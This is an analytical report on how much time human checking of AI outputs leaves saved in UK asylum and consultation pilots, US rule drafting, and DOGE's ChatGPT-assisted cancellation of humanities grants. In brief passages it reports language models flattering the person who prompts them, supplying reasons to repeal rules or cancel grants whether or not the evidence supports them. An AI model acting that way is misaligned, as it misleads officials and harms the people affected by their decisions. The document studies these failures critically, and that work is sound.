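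The table below assumes that such a check takes an hour and finds every flaw. Only the 23 minutes and the 9% come from the pilot.

| Check by specialists | Checking time per case | Time saved per case | Flawed summaries reaching caseworkers, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 min | 23 min | 90 |
| Every summary | 60 min | −39 min | 0 |
| 300 summaries in every 10,000 | 2 min | 21 min | 87 |

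The choice matters because the tools have moved beyond the pilot. Alsherif wrote in *Saving time, risking lives* (2026) that caseworkers were already using the policy search and that the Home Office would roll out the summaries in January 2026. In a March 2026 answer, a minister still cited the pilot's figure of 23 minutes (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

For every 1,000 cases, stopping the specialists' check would save the Home Office about 380 hours but let 90 flawed summaries reach caseworkers. The saving would disappear if each flawed summary led to an average of just over four hours of later work. Many flaws would presumably be harmless or easy to notice, but a wrong refusal that ends in an appeal could well take far more than four hours. This calculation leaves out the harm to the applicant.

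### What the caseworkers could check against

Caseworkers had the transcript, but the summaries did not show which part of it each statement came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said the missing references were why they saved little time. In a survey after the first round, 77% of respondents said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Only 26 people answered, so the 23% represents about six caseworkers.

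References would have helped caseworkers check the statements in a summary, but not find omissions. Suppose an applicant mentions once, on page 38, that the police detained her brother. If the summary omits this, it will have no reference to the detention, and the caseworker will learn of it only by reading page 38.

The Home Office says the summary does not replace any stage of the process, so caseworkers still work from the transcript. They can read a good deal in the remaining 49 minutes, but the 23 minutes saved must come from something they stopped doing. The saving is harmless if they used to spend that time leafing back and forth to remind themselves what the claim was about, but not if they now skim pages they used to read, because they are then spending less time on the check itself. The pilot measured only total time, so its results don't show which explains the saving.

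A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, stresses that both tools write new text for the decision-maker instead of only indexing the existing material. This distinction is useful because an index to the transcript would also save the caseworker leafing back and forth, but would not add a second account of the interview that might be wrong.

### Whether the decisions were any good

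The Home Office concluded that the tools did not appear to make decisions better or worse. Its quality assessors had reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and upheld similar proportions, and they traced none of the failures to the summaries. The Home Office did not publish the proportions or the sample size. The summary pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Even if the assessors had reviewed all of these cases and upheld 85% (a figure assumed for illustration), the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so they could easily have missed a moderate decline in quality.

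A more serious problem with the comparison is that the specialists had already removed the summaries they found to be flawed, so the pilot could show at best that screened summaries do no harm. It did not test what caseworkers do with a flawed one. The Home Office looked for over-reliance by asking users, and none of those interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. Such assurances are weak evidence, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The caseworkers in the asylum pilots also reported their own timings.

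The Home Office acknowledges that the pilots were small and recommends a full evaluation after deployment. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Open Rights Group, calls for published findings, independent review and guidance for caseworkers. It would be especially valuable to know how long a proper check of a summary takes and how many flawed summaries caseworkers catch without the specialists' help. The Home Office could measure the first by timing caseworkers and the second by planting errors in summaries of closed cases.

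The policy search saved more time. Fifty caseworkers used it and 30 did not, and users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 when writing the decision. The tool gives references, and the Home Office designed it so that caseworkers still need to open the full country note. If they did, the 37 minutes already account for the time they spent checking. But the evidence on accuracy is limited. Users said that 82% of their queries returned enough information and references, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that the tool represented the notes accurately. The Home Office reported no specialist check like the one that found errors in 9% of the summaries. Opening the cited note also would not show a caseworker that the search had missed a more relevant one.

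### Sorting 50,000 responses

The British government runs roughly 600 public consultations a year. Officials or contractors usually read a selection of the responses, draw up a list of themes, and then record which themes each response mentions. Consult, a tool built by a government team called the Incubator for AI, proposes the themes and uses a language model to assign them to each response.

Consult's best-known use was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. According to the government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

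Twenty-two hours spread over 50,000 responses is 1.6 seconds each, so the experts cannot have checked them all. The Independent Water Commission (2025) says it compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample. It also reports that 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through organised campaigns, which makes the total less impressive. It separately considered two of those campaigns, totalling 4,146 responses, that did not follow its questionnaire. Its policy experts individually analysed the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations, where a misreading could do most damage.

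The machine's time is negligible here, so the time saved is roughly *h* − *s*·*c*. None of the published evaluations timed people sorting the same responses from scratch, so *h* is uncertain. The government estimates that manual analysis takes 75,000 working days a year, or about 125 days (roughly 900 hours) per consultation. This estimate comes from an announcement promoting the tool, but even if it is several times too high, 22 hours of checking is very little by comparison.

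Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) found in *Consult Evaluation* that reviewers on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures took a median of 23 seconds to check Consult's themes for a response. They spent longer on longer responses, which suggests that they were reading them. Sorting responses by hand also requires reading them, so checking every response saves only the effort of choosing themes. The reviewers still felt that Consult had saved them a lot of time, though there was no comparison group to confirm it. They said they would rather not check every response in future, but wanted more confidence in the results first.

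Some of the work had also moved to an earlier stage. Policy staff had to approve the list of themes before Consult could assign them. This took several rounds, which did not get easier. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations. Drawing up themes by hand is also demanding, so it is unclear how much of this work was extra.

### Agreement between Consult and people

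The evaluations compare Consult with reviewers using the F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. A perfect match scores 1. If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A, Consult has found half the themes and added no wrong ones, so its score is 2 ÷ (1/0.5 + 1/1), or about 0.67.

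In the largest evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) on disability benefit reform, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses for the Department for Work and Pensions.

| Responses | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier evaluation) |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Benefit reform, main consultation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
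| Benefit reform, campaign responses, first round | 0.42 and 0.46 | 0.48 |

Sorting by theme is subjective, so agreement between people is the right standard, and Consult comes close to or exceeds it. But the design of the benefit evaluation favours the tool. Reviewers saw Consult's themes and changed those they disagreed with, leaving 73% of responses unchanged. Suppose two equally good reviewers each independently change a random 27% of responses. Each agrees completely with Consult on 73% of responses, but both leave the same response unchanged only 53% of the time. Consult would then appear closer to each reviewer than they are to each other, even if it were no better than they are. Automation bias could add to this effect. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute avoided the problem in part of their evaluation of a similar tool by comparing it with people who had not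 seen its answers.

The press release also states that Consult's output matched that of one or both groups of water experts 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one, so the F1 scores are a fairer comparison.

The campaign responses are more worrying, given that campaigns supplied 96% of the responses to the Water Commission. In a second round with one reviewer per response, Consult's score on the benefit campaign rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI found this encouraging but did not explain why the score had nearly doubled. Revised themes may account for some of the rise, as may reviewers accepting more of what they see.

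For policy, the ranking of themes usually matters more than any single label. On most questions in the benefit consultation, the reviewers' changes barely altered the ranking. Review does sometimes change which theme comes first, however. On one Scottish question, Consult counted 318 responses for its most common theme and 277 for the next, but after review the totals were 250 and 329. A minister using the unreviewed counts would hardly be misled about the public's main concerns, but a press release using them would name the wrong top concern.

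### What a sample can establish

An agency that checks a sample needs to know how much it can conclude from the result. If a share *p* of all outputs is wrong, the probability that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no error is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. If the true error rate were above 1%, a clean sample of 300 would therefore turn up less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% means. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample is 3 divided by *n*.

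A sample of 300 checks is about as informative for 50,000 responses as for 5,000, and at 23 seconds each the checks take less than two hours. Sampling therefore saves more time in larger consultations. Checking 70,738 benefit responses, at the median of 19 seconds, would take about 370 hours. After the consultation closed, the Incubator for AI had reviewers check a further 200 responses to each of the 17 questions, which would take about 18 hours at the same pace. Consult had drawn up the themes before all the responses were in, and the later ones might have been different. The result was slightly better than in the earlier check.

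A sample with no errors found is weaker evidence if checkers miss some errors. If they catch only 60% of errors, finding none in 300 outputs is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%. The sample may also contain too few cases from a particular group. If only 15 of the 300 asylum summaries concern applicants from one country, and all 15 are correct, the error rate for that country could still be as high as 18%. The Home Office similarly said its pilots were too small to test for different outcomes across all groups of applicants.

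Even a perfect sample misses most individual errors. If 1% of 10,000 summaries are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three of the 100 errors. The remaining 97 or so will reach caseworkers with nothing to mark them as wrong. Knowing that 99% of summaries are right doesn't tell a caseworker whether a particular applicant's summary omits her brother's detention.

In a consultation, a team can use a sample to correct the result as well as to measure the error. Reviewers of the benefit responses added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult had assigned too few. A team that found the same pattern in a sample could adjust the totals for all responses without finding out which ones were wrong. Asylum claims can't be corrected this way, because errors in different people's cases do not cancel out.

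### What councils know about their own checking

Most public bodies lack figures like these. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and technical specialists about AI in the British public sector between June and August 2025. Participants said that discussions in local councils rarely covered error rates or rework. One found the return on investment "really hard to prove", partly because councils count the benefits in hours saved, which do not show up as budget cuts. *Fault Lines* concludes that councils buy AI more because they fear falling behind than because they have evidence that it works. The sample is small and not representative, but it suggests that many councils lack the figures they would need to use the formula.

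The same participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment of someone's care needs. The summary "called out something completely different", and the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read it. The story is second-hand, and it is unclear whether she went back to the assessment or knew the client well enough to see the mistake. Checking only a sample of summaries could have protected this client only if the sample had included this one. We also can't tell from the story how often other social workers miss such errors, because they can't report the ones they don't notice.

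### Where checking leaves a saving

Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, argues in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* that if a tool saves ten minutes of drafting but an experienced colleague then spends fifteen minutes checking the draft, the work has moved to the colleague. He accepts that this may still be a sensible trade, provided the organisation knows who is doing the checking. In the asylum pilot, technical specialists did the checking, and the published saving did not include their time.

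AI still saves a lot of time after checking when officials need a reliable overall picture and no one's rights depend on a single output. Sorting consultation responses meets both conditions, as long as people choose the themes carefully and read the submissions that matter most. AI can also save time in individual cases if the official can quickly confirm each statement the decision relies on, as with the policy search. The search could still miss a relevant note, so an agency would need to test how often this happens.

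In a case that could change someone's life, fully checking a summary of a long file means reading the file, which uses up most of the time saved. The summary could still be useful. A caseworker who read the transcript first and the summary afterwards might notice a point they had overlooked, and would be better able to spot the tool's mistakes. The Home Office could then use the tool to improve decisions, but it could no longer count on saving 23 minutes per case.

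## Transport regulations drafted by a language model

When a US agency makes a regulation, it must publish its reasons, and a court can strike the regulation down if they are inadequate. Anyone checking a draft must therefore check its reasoning as well as its facts. In 2025 and 2026, two parts of the Trump administration planned to have language models do most of the drafting, including writing the reasons. One of them, the US DOGE Service, allowed far too little time for a real check. The Transportation Department's schedule might allow enough, provided its staff don't have many drafts to check at once. Members of the public can also comment on most proposed regulations and challenge final ones in court, and they may find mistakes that officials missed. However, they often find them late, and only if the agency discloses enough information.

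### Two plans for faster rules

DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, associated with Elon Musk. In the summer of 2025, the Washington Post obtained its proposal to use an AI tool to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE expected AI to automate the research, the writing and the analysis of public comments. Silver reports in *AI for Federal Rulemaking* that two agencies had already piloted the tool. DOGE claimed that the housing department had used it to complete decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write all of its "deregulations".

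Another tool, SweetREX, was still in development in August 2025. The advocacy group Public Citizen says SweetREX could choose regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with the agency deciding whether to require human approval. Ascher and Lewis note that the wave of repeals DOGE had predicted for the autumn did not happen.

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect or even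 very good.

More than 100 employees had seen a demonstration the month before. The presenter told them that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, and asked the audience for a topic. He typed some keywords, and Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the rule itself. Employees understood that their job would be to proofread.

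A staff member told ProPublica that by then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. As of early October 2026, the department does not appear to have identified any published rule as AI-drafted, and no court appears to have ruled on one. The department may have published such a rule without saying so.

In *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, Lee (2026) reported in August that the department also uses AI agents later in the process, to sort public comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral.

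### What 2.4 hours leaves for checking

DOGE estimated that revoking one section of a regulation takes 36 staff hours (30 from lawyers and six from policy analysts) and that its tool would cut this to 2.4 hours. In the time-saved formula, *h* is 36 hours, and *d* plus the checking time is 2.4 hours, or 144 minutes.

DOGE set aside 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal, according to Ascher and Lewis. That is long enough to look up two citations, at five minutes each, or to read about 3,000 words once. Even if the software did everything else and a lawyer spent all 144 minutes checking, she could look up at most 28 citations. An official with 12 minutes can notice that a paragraph makes no sense, but can hardly find out whether the repeal would have an effect that the draft omits.

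Using the model could still save time with a proper check, however. If a lawyer spent two working days on each section in addition to the 2.4 hours, the total would be about 18 hours, half of DOGE's baseline. On DOGE's figures, the critics are wrong that full checking takes as long as doing the work by hand. DOGE could have promised to halve the work while keeping a serious review.

But DOGE's baseline of 36 hours for the entire process of revoking a section is doubtful. Silver, who spent more than 12 years at the consumer bureau and helped write about a dozen of its proposed and final rules, finds that figure much harder to believe than the predicted saving. He gives the example of a provision the bureau is considering revoking, which bans lenders from tying a loan officer's pay to the interest rate on the loan. Seven lawyers and economists worked nearly full time for over a year on the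 2013 rule that contains it, or roughly 12,000 hours. A much smaller team could revoke the provision, but they would have to deal with the underlying statute, which is far stricter than the rule and would automatically take over. A tool that deletes the paragraph would therefore leave lenders worse off, which is presumably the opposite of what a deregulator wants.

Much of the work Silver describes is arguing over options with leadership, consulting other offices, estimating costs and benefits, and talking to the companies and groups affected, rather than drafting. If revoking a section takes 360 hours in total (an invented figure) and AI removes the same 33.6 hours, the saving falls from 93% to 9%.

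The Transportation Department's 30-day target is easier to defend. It allows about 21 working days, or roughly 170 hours for each person assigned to a rule. If Gemini needs only 20 minutes of that, the staff could in principle spend weeks on the analysis and on checking the draft. They may not get those weeks if many drafts arrive at once, and Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone". The department also has fewer people to do the checking. It had 57,000 employees, but has shrunk by almost 4,000 during Trump's second term and lost more than 100 lawyers.

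The 30 days also end before the public has seen anything, and the remaining steps can take months. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) is a rule about how the department makes rules. The department proposed it on 16 May 2025, received 18 comments, most of them supportive, and published the final version on 27 April 2026. A faster first draft would not have shortened the more than 11 months between the proposal and the final rule.

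### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic steps. The agency publishes a notice of its proposed rule, and anyone may send comments. The agency must consider them, and when it publishes the final rule it must explain its reasons and answer the significant objections. To repeal a rule, the agency must follow the same steps and also explain why it has changed its mind.

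People affected by the rule can then sue, and a court must set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision, not whether they would have chosen the same policy. Lawyers call the agency's duty to show this connection reasoned decision-making. Under Supreme Court precedent, a rule fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or made a decision too implausible to be a difference of view or a product of expertise.

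Language models are prone to several of these failures. They invent facts, and they may overlook material in a long file, which is a serious weakness when the file holds years of studies and comments. They also tend to agree with the person who prompts them. An official who asks for reasons to repeal a rule will probably get some, whether or not the evidence favours repeal.

Human staff make such mistakes too, and agency heads have always signed documents that other people wrote. What the law demands of an official who signs a draft by a machine is less settled. Ascher and Lewis, who work for the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that it demands substantive human involvement of several kinds:

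- The agency should justify relying on the model, as it already must when it uses a mathematical model. It should explain how it chose the model and prompted it, how it validated the outputs, and why it considers them reliable.
- Officials should deliberate themselves. An agency that approves a course of action chosen by a language model after a 12-minute review has, in their view, given up its duty to think and explain.
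- People should make an independent effort to review the public's comments.
- Officials should stay open to changing their minds, which may be impossible if the only reader of the objections is a model prompted to reject them.

The last point is the weakest legally, because Ascher and Lewis know of no case where a court has disqualified a rulemaking official for having a closed mind. They call their whole analysis provisional and concede that the rubber-stamping they describe may prove unrealistic. They cite DOGE's former general counsel, who wrote that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI.

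They do not estimate how long the human work would take. Ascher (2026) takes up that question in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an essay in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*. He proposes that agencies should not use a model for a task when verifying the output takes about as much effort as doing the analysis, or more. A lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule complies with one particular court case. Checking that the rule complies with every relevant case is much harder, because the lawyer would have to search for the ones the model missed. Asylum caseworkers faced the same difficulty with omissions from the summaries.

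Checking a drafted rule can therefore take less work than writing it. But it may take as much work to check the claims that rules most often depend on, such as the claim that the agency has considered all the important alternatives.

### The case for drafting with AI

The Transportation Department's argument is mostly about speed. Writing a complex regulation can take months or years, and if a safety rule arrives two years late, people may die in the meantime. The presenter in December also described most of the preamble, the long explanation printed before a rule, as "word salad" that Gemini could easily supply. The department did not answer ProPublica's questions, so these arguments come from meeting notes and the recollections of staff who mostly disliked the plan, and the department might make a better case in public.

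The remark about word salad nonetheless shows the flaw in the 80% to 90% estimate. A preamble contains a lot of boilerplate, but it also gives the agency's reasons, which a court will examine. Even if 90% of the words are boilerplate, most of the work may be in writing the rest.

Ascher makes a better case for using language models, although he is a critic of the department's plan. He would treat them like junior staff, because managers already know how to supervise fallible subordinates. The models can review the literature, set out competing views, look for weaknesses in a proposal and improve the prose. He expects agencies to keep using AI after this administration, because the next one will have a lot to do with fewer staff. But he says agencies should generate only as much text as their available staff can review, more senior people should review whatever shapes the substance of a rule,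 and reviewers should see the prompts. He also suggests asking the model the same question more than once, because differences between its answers can reveal uncertainty. He concludes that these conditions should generally rule out plans to automate most of the work on a rule.

Silver, too, wants agencies to use AI, and suggests starting with two tasks. One is the first sorting and summarising of comments. The other is compiling the consumer bureau's report on small businesses' views, which is required for some rules and largely follows a template. Staff would still do the analysis in both.

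Jones and Ünel offer the best legal reply to Ascher and Lewis in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* The Act does not forbid an agency from letting software gather evidence or even recommend a policy. If the agency bases the final rule on evidence, answers the significant comments and explains the rule coherently, they think a court is unlikely to ask how it used AI, unless something else arouses suspicion. If the agency does not do these things, the court will strike down the rule whoever wrote it. They still advise caution. An agency may be on firmer legal ground if it has a model set out three possible standards and then chooses among them than if it adopts the single standard a model proposes.

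One recent ruling fits their prediction. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reported in early September 2026 that a federal judge had blocked grant notices from the Department of Health and Human Services that limited funding for preventing teenage pregnancy to abstinence programmes. According to the opinion, quoted in The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*, some of the studies cited in the notices appeared not to exist or not to support the claims made for them, which the judge called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He found the notices probably arbitrary and capricious, but he inferred the use of AI from the errors. He also faulted the department for giving no explanation or evidence for requiring abstinence programmes everywhere, which would have counted against notices written entirely by people. The ruling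 is preliminary and concerns grants, so it is only a rough guide to how courts will treat regulations.

If Jones and Ünel are right, the courts will catch careless uses of AI but few others. A fluent draft with real citations and a tidy answer to every comment could survive a court challenge even if no official had thought about the policy. That should worry anyone who relies on courts to enforce human oversight, because language models are best at producing fluent drafts. Litigation can still reveal officials' prompts, as it did with the cancelled humanities grants, but someone has to sue first.

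### A rule drafted by an older model

In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) compared an AI-drafted regulation with the Transportation Department's own final rule on five provisions. In 2021 the department had proposed that airlines refund baggage fees when bags arrive late. About 29 people and organisations commented, including 14 airlines and four consumer groups. Raso gave the proposal and all the substantive comments to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and asked it to write a final rule.

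The draft followed the right format, but it was too thin to save staff much time. It ignored comments or answered them with conclusions but no reasons, and it read more like a summary of a rule than a rule. It agreed with the department's final rule on two of the provisions and departed from it on the other three, each time in the airlines' favour.

Raso suspected that the number of airline comments had swayed the model. He asked for a second draft and supplied only four comments, two from airline associations and two from the consumer side, which together covered most of the issues. This draft was closer to the real rule.

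| | Department's final rule | Draft from all comments | Draft from four comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due on domestic flights after | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| Refund due on international flights after | 15 or 30 hours, depending on the flight's length | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Clock starts when | the passenger can leave the plane | the passenger reports the bag missing | the passenger can leave the plane |
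| Clock can stop when | the passenger collects the bag or the airline delivers it | the bag is ready at the airport and the airline has said so | the bag reaches the passenger or an agreed place |

An agency is supposed to weigh how persuasive comments are. A model that counted them instead would be a serious problem, because interest groups could steer a draft by sending in more comments. The test doesn't prove that the model did this. The second draft also drew on much less text. In addition, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so ruling out chance would take several drafts from each set of comments. The department's own rule reflects a policy choice that another administration might make differently, so it can't be treated as the correct answer either.

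The comparison does show how little a proofreader could do. The figure of "18 hours" doesn't look like a mistake. The draft justified it by citing the difficulties faced by airlines with infrequent flights, and described it as the most the statute allowed. To see that the draft favoured the airlines, an official would need to know the comments well enough to form their own view, which would mean doing much of the work the draft was meant to save.

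The model did better at summarising comments. Its summaries generally captured the main points. Raso thought they could save staff a lot of time and make them less likely to overlook something, though a person would still have to review the summaries.

Much more capable models have since replaced the one that produced these results. Newer models can take in more material and write at greater length, so they may no longer produce such a thin draft. Someone would have to test again whether they still favour the side with more comments. That test would need a different rule, because newer models may have seen the real baggage rule in their training data.

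### Whether the public catches what staff miss

Public comment brings in people who know what officials don't and have a reason to check proposals. An airline with two flights a week to an island knows at once that a 12-hour deadline will be hard to meet. After the comments on the baggage proposal, the department added a longer deadline for long international flights, which it had originally declined to do. It also decided to measure the delay until passengers have their bags, noting the burden of a trip back to the airport. Commenters can expose an invented study just as easily by searching for it.

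The department relies on public comment to check facts as well as policy. In its 2026 rule on rulemaking, it agreed to publish the complaints it uses to support a proposed rule, or a summary if there are too many. It refused to stop using complaints it was still investigating, reasoning that commenters could dispute whether they were true.

However, commenters find the errors that hurt them, and some groups have far more capacity to look than others. If Claude's draft had been the proposal, the consumer groups would have had to notice its tilt, and there were four of them compared with 14 airlines. Some rules attract very little attention. An agency that published ten times as many proposals would also overwhelm the outsiders who read them, most of whom have other jobs.

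Public comment also comes late. Jones and Ünel observe that agencies more or less settle a rule before they ask for comments, and that interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit. The public usually sees mistakes introduced in the final version only once the rule is law. For rules that cost $100 million or more a year, the department now requires an additional notice before or after the proposal, which gives the public another chance to comment. Silver notes, however, that the White House has encouraged agencies to use an exception in the Act to withdraw, without notice or comment, regulations they consider plainly unlawful.

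Commenters also need to know what to check. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a comment his organisation sent to the federal personnel office about a proposed rule. The organisation asked whether the office had used AI and, if so, which product, with what prompts and outputs, and how staff had validated the results. Agencies must already disclose the critical facts and data behind a proposal, but Ascher admits that this duty may not cover every use of AI. He thinks agencies probably must give a reasoned reply to comments that make a legal case for disclosure. Requests outside the comment process may go unanswered. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes a legal complaint alleging that agencies had failed to answer freedom-of-information requests on the subject.

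### When AI reads the comments too

When a rule attracts many comments, agency staff rarely read them all themselves. The consumer bureau's 2017 rule on payday loans, which Silver worked on, drew more than 1.4 million comments, and the bureau needed a large number of contractors to process them. At a July 2026 panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled contractors who photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces. Software now does this quickly and, in his view, rather effectively.

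DOGE allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment. For 1.4 million comments, that is just under four hours, enough to read 233 of them for a minute each. This is a defensible way to test whether the software sorts comments correctly. If it sorted all 233 correctly, its error rate would probably be below about 1.3%. But for the 29 comments on baggage fees, the allowance is less than a third of a second, so nobody would read any of them. An agency doesn't need AI for 29 comments, because an official can read them in a day or two.

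Even in a large rulemaking, sampling is less useful than it was for the British consultations, where the overall picture mattered. An American agency has to answer every significant objection, including one that a single engineer raises on page 40 of a technical submission. If the agency overlooks it, it can lose the whole rule. Tools that sort comments into support and opposition help little, because the law requires the agency to consider what the commenters' arguments are and how good they are.

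Ascher considers it an open question whether agencies can verify AI summaries of large numbers of comments without having staff read the comments themselves. He suggests having the model summarise the comments on a past rule and comparing the result with the agency's own analysis. For a new rule, staff could independently pick out significant comments and check whether the summary includes them. In Britain, the Independent Water Commission took a simpler approach and had its experts read the long submissions themselves. This would work for American rules too, but it favours organisations that have the resources to write long submissions.

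An agency could also misuse the tool deliberately. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, another speaker on the July panel, warned that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. Case law offers some protection, since the federal appeals court in Washington has said that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis see no reason why a skewed summary by a machine should be legally safer.

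Using the same model to draft the rule, summarise the objections and write the replies is the riskiest arrangement. If the model missed a problem when drafting, it may well treat a comment about that problem as unimportant, and an official who reads only the summary will never learn that anyone raised it. Unlike the asylum applicant whose summary leaves out her brother's detention, the commenter can at least read the final rule, see that it doesn't answer their objection, and sue if they can afford a lawyer.

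## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and films. It had used ChatGPT to help choose which ones to cancel. People took part at every stage. ChatGPT's answers were short and easy to check, but the two men who drew up the list accepted them without checking. The case therefore lends little support to the claim that AI reasoning is too complex to review.

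### How DOGE chose the grants

Most of what is known about the process comes from a federal judge's ruling of 7 May 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). McMahon reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

NEH normally awards grants slowly. Outside experts review the applications, staff make recommendations, a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the chair, and the chair decides. An official with about 20 years at the agency could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, whose recipients had broken the terms.

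In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's link to DEI and similar subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or assessed grants before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

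Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters, or about 20 words. He did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and he admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term.

| Project | ChatGPT's answer | Its reason, in short |
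|---|---|---|
| Digitising radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra | Yes | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | It celebrates Dutch colonial culture |
| An edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome | Yes | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | It recognises their contributions |
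| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | It focuses on veterans |

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is possible but untested. The wording of the question alone may explain the answers, since almost any humanities project relates "at all" to diversity in some sense.

Fox and Cavanaugh combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description, its size and how much money was left. They did not open the applications or the projects' websites.

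Their lists went to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. ChatGPT's explanations appeared in them under the heading "DEI Rationale", but nobody told him where the explanations came from. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that funding should continue wherever the rationale showed no link to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

Fox sent the cancellation notices from an address outside the agency. They carried McDonald's signature, but he testified that he had not typed it himself. One version told recipients that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and invited them to contact McDonald with urgent questions. It did not mention ChatGPT or give a reason specific to the project. Recipients were left to hold McDonald accountable, though he had not chosen which grants to cancel and could not later explain why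 DOGE had kept some and cancelled others.

### A check that would have taken a week

The spreadsheet rows that McMahon cites for the prompt contain 1,162 descriptions. Assuming two minutes each, one person could have compared every answer with its description in about 39 hours. The reviewer could have checked the answer about the Boston Pops without knowing how ChatGPT reached it, because the description was in the same spreadsheet. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the explanations, he agreed that several identified no link to DEI.

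Reading the applications would have taken longer. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, so at an hour per application, one person would have needed 37 weeks and a team of 20 just under two weeks. DOGE spent three weeks on the whole process. Reviewers could often have started from the assessments NEH made when it awarded the grants.

McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed any of ChatGPT's explanations. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. Almost no outputs were checked, so a reviewer's skill at catching errors hardly mattered.

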